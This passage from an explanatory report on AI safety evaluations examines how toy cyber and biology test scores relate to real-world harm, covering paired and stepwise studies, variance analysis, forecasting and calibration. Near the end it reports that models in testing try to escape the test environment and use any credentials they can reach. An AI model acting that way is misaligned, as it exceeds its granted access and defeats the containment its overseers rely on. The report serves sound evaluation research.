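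Claude Sonnet 5 improved with an attack harness, which is a reason to test that claim rather than assume it. But Irregular's separate evaluation makes the claim more plausible. Beam succeeded on 43% to 60% of Irregular's narrow tasks, depending on the category, and completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam, as tested, did not materially change the threat. Together, the two evaluations are reasonable evidence for the "Limited" rating, but they don't show what Beam could do if someone retrained it.

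The evidence from Reflection's biology trial is much weaker. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but most of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56.

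Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't show this, because it had no control group working without an AI model. It was also very small. If one model had raised the share of people with a nonzero score from 10% to 40%, a trial with ten people in each group would have found a statistically significant difference only about 15% of the time. The Kimi K3 user who scored 56 is another reason for doubt, because a model that helps only one novice in ten could still matter if many people have access to it.

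## How can the link between test and field be measured?

Amazon, Meta and Reflection all had to assume how their test results related to real-world harm, because nobody had measured the relationship. Researchers could measure it in several ways, but all of them require a field result to compare with the test result. Field results are hard to get because attacking real targets is often dangerous, expensive or illegal.

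### The same models on toy and real targets

In a paired study, researchers run the same models on matched toy and real targets. They might sample 50 flaws in real web applications and build a small program around the same kind of flaw for each one. Every model gets the same tools and token budget on both versions. Suppose one model produces these results:

| | Solved the real target | Failed on the real target |
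|---|---|---|
| Solved the toy target | 19 | 21 |
| Failed on the toy target | 1 | 9 |

The model solved 80% of the toy targets and 40% of the real ones. After solving a toy target, it solved the matching real one 48% of the time (19 of 40), compared with 10% (1 of 10) after failing. The overall success rates can't show this link, because they could be the same even if toy results gave no information about real ones.

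The study of a live university network came close to this design, since two of the models it tested also attempted Cybench, but Cybench's puzzles didn't match the flaws on the network. Researchers also legally need permission from every network's owner, and organizations that agree may have better defenses than those that refuse. Testing copies of the networks avoids the legal problem but leaves out the employees and security staff.

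AI research is easier to study this way because a developer can use its own work as the field. Developers test whether models can automate this research partly because progress might then become too fast for people to oversee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are changing the company's own work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

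*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with time horizons estimated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and in a small comparison its own staff finished the same tasks 5 to 18 times as fast. If OpenAI's figures use its own staff's time, this difference alone could shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam also converted scores on a combined index into horizons, which adds another source of error.

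### One realistic feature at a time

A paired study can show that toy and real targets give different results without showing why. In a stepwise study, researchers start with a toy target, add one realistic feature, such as an active defender, and run the same models again. ExploitGym did something similar by switching exploit mitigations back on.

Features can also interact. Suppose a model takes over a plain cyber range in 80% of runs. Adding clutter lowers this to 60%, and adding a defender instead lowers it to 50%. If the effects added up, the model would succeed in 30% of runs with both. But the success rate might be 10%, because clutter slows the model down and gives the defender more time to notice it.

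To detect such interactions, researchers must test combinations of features. Two features make four versions of the range, and five make 32. Running each of the 32 versions ten times, at the $168 median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, would cost about $54,000 in usage for one model, plus the cost of building them. Researchers can save money by testing a well-chosen subset, but then they can't separate all the interactions. The design's main weakness is that it covers only features researchers have thought of and can simulate.

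### How messy is the task?

METR tried a less demanding approach by rating the tasks it already had. It listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time, and gave each task one point for every feature present. Its tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

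AI agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. If the same trend continued, the success rate on a task with 10 points would be more than 50 percentage points lower than on the average task, but METR had no tasks that messy to check.

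Messiness did not appear to slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. In METR's original results, however, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the main finding. The trend helps safety testers predict when models will be able to do messy work, but the success rate is a better guide to what models can do now.

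The way testers score a task also matters. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. This gap matters less for exploits, which a program can check, than for plans for long attacks, which may need human judgment.

METR's latest results show a similar gap. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*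 (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of messiness, because designing an evaluation differs from fixing a program in many other ways. A stepwise study could isolate it by giving models the same programming task with clear instructions and then with vague ones.

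### Separating the model from the task

A score may be low because the model is weak, because the task is hard, or because this particular model does badly on this particular task. Generalizability theory estimates how much each of these contributes to the variance in scores. Suppose two models attack two targets:

| | Website | Company network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
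| Model B | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Model A is 10 points above the overall average, and scores on the website are 15 points above it, so we would expect Model A to score 75% on the website. It scored 80%, and the extra 5 points are the interaction between model and task. Researchers can't separate this interaction from chance unless they repeat the runs. Applying the standard formulas to the four scores gives a variance of 150 for models, 400 for tasks and 100 for the interaction.

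Researchers can use these variances to work out how reliable a test with *n* tasks would be, where 1 is perfect:

*reliability for ranking models* = 150 / (150 + 100/*n*)

*reliability for estimating their level* = 150 / (150 + 500/*n*)

With two tasks, the reliabilities are 0.75 for ranking and 0.38 for level. With ten tasks, they are 0.94 and 0.75. Estimating the level requires more tasks than ranking does because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts every model's score. Repeating the same two tasks a hundred times would reduce chance error but wouldn't make the selection more representative.

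Ho, a Stanford student, used this method in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Four models attacked a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant, and were scored on safety rather than hacking skill. A model lost points for harmful actions, such as exposing personal data, or if the target stopped functioning. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the variance in scores, the interaction between model and target for 22.2%, and differences between the two targets for 2.8%. Reliability was 0.871 for ranking the models and 0.857 for measuring the level of their scores.

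Those reliabilities are less impressive than they look because they partly reflect the difference between models that made progress and models that hardly did. Two of the four models found at most one flaw on each target and received identical safety scores on both targets.

Applying the same formulas to the share of flaws each model found attributes about 60% of the variance to models and 40% to the interaction. GPT-5.1 Mini found eight of the website's 11 flaws and Claude Haiku found seven. At the water plant, Claude Haiku found eight of ten and GPT-5.1 Mini found two. Testing only the website would have ranked them in the wrong order for the plant. Ho ran each combination once, so chance may explain some of these differences, and warns against treating the results as a definitive ranking.

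In a paired study, researchers can treat the setting, toy or real, as another source of variance. A large effect of setting would mean that toy scores overstate or understate field success on average. A large interaction between model and setting would mean that toy scores can also rank the models incorrectly. But with only three or four models, the estimates would be very imprecise.

### New flaws and current systems

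Researchers can check for memorization by rebuilding an old test with newly disclosed flaws, as OpenAI did with its test on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The main weakness of this method is that scores may drop only because the new flaws are harder. To correct for this, researchers can keep the rules the same and give both sets of flaws to a control model trained before either set became public.

Suppose a new model's score falls from 90% on the old flaws to 40% on the new ones, and the control model's falls from 30% to 15%. On the S-shaped curve that exam designers use, an increase in difficulty that lowers 30% to 15% would lower 90% to about 79%. The remaining fall, from 79% to 40%, would be evidence of memorization. This calculation assumes the new flaws are harder for both models by the same amount.

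Researchers can get closer to real-world conditions by testing models on current products, as Irregular does. They choose the products before running any model, work on isolated copies and count failures as well as successes. When a model finds a flaw, they confirm it, tell the manufacturer privately and wait for a fix before publishing the details. They also need to keep the unfixed version to give later models the same test.

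Isolating models during tests is getting harder. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that models try to escape the test environment and use any keys they can reach. Testers can remove real credentials and cut outside connections, but this makes the test less realistic.

Secrecy is another problem, because outsiders can't check the link between test and field without seeing the results. Axios reported in July 2026 that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Newsroom America describes METR's November study of AI progress at Anthropic as heavily redacted. METR (2025) has contributed to two disclosure standards. STREAM covers what companies should reveal about their evaluations, starting with chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Testers could also publish each model's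 score on the simplified test, field success rate and number of attempts without describing the attacks. Those numbers are enough to measure the link and would give attackers little help.

### Predictions made in advance

After a field result is known, people can easily find a reason why the test scores should have led them to expect it. To prevent this, researchers can use the test scores to predict field outcomes and record those predictions as probabilities before the field study begins. They can then score each prediction by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an attack failed, a prediction that gave it a 90% chance of success would score 0.81, and one that gave it a 60% chance would score 0.36.

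Researchers could also give the toy scores to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters. If those forecasters did no better than the others, the scores would have added little useful information. The forecasters in the Active Site trial were not divided this way, but their predictions showed how far the result differed from what experts expected.

Researchers can score a prediction only if they measure the outcome well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's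 range of 15 to 40 hours. Forecasts of field results are even harder to assess than this forecast of a test result, because few field studies exist and a handful of good or bad forecasts could be luck.

### Trials every six months

New models also come out before most field studies finish. Developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, proposes in a post for METR that researchers run an in-depth trial about every six months. Developers would still test each new model with quick benchmarks, and researchers would use the trials to check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people could do.

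Righetti argues that cost is less of an obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Researchers can reuse a benchmark on new models, but models often outscore experts within months, after which the benchmark no longer helps rule out danger. At the same price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

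Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is harder. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But measuring each model's effect separately would require more participants. Even with 153 people, the trial could not measure one combined effect precisely.

Righetti limits the proposal to releases that developers can largely reverse, which excludes open-weight models. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its benchmarks suggested, the developer can strengthen its safeguards. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

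### From a toy score to a field success rate

Once researchers have both results for enough models, they can fit a line that converts toy scores into predicted field success. This is called calibration. Suppose they have these results for ten models:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy score (%) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
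| Field success (%) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

The best-fitting straight line is

*field success* = 0.2 × *toy score* − 1

and it misses the ten field results by an average of 0.8 percentage points. For a new model with a toy score of 40%, the line predicts 7% field success, with a 95% prediction interval of about 5% to 9%.

Now suppose the new model scores 90% on the toy test. The line predicts 17%. The standard error of a prediction is

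*s* √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

where *s* is the typical size of the misses (here 1), *n* is the number of models, *x* is the new toy score and *x̄* is the average of the old ones. The last term grows as the new model moves away from the data. At 90%, the standard error is 1.64, which gives an interval of about 13% to 21%.

That interval is far too narrow if the true relationship isn't straight. An S-shaped curve fits the ten models almost as well, with an average miss of 0.9 points, but it predicts 40% field success for the new model, 23 points more than the line does. The results from the ten models don't show which is right, because the line and the curve barely differ for toy scores between 10% and 55%.

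A straight line can also mislead within the range of the data. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

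The ten models may also give less information than ten independent ones would. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may do unexpectedly well or badly in the field together. If two developers had each made five of the models, and the errors within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would give about as much information about average field success as 3.3 independent models (10 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). Adding models from other developers would help more than adding new versions of the same models.

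Researchers can reduce the error for a new model by making the toy test harder, so that the model no longer scores near the top, and running the older models on it too, to keep the scores comparable. They still need a field test of the new model, or of another about as capable, to find out whether the line or the curve was right.
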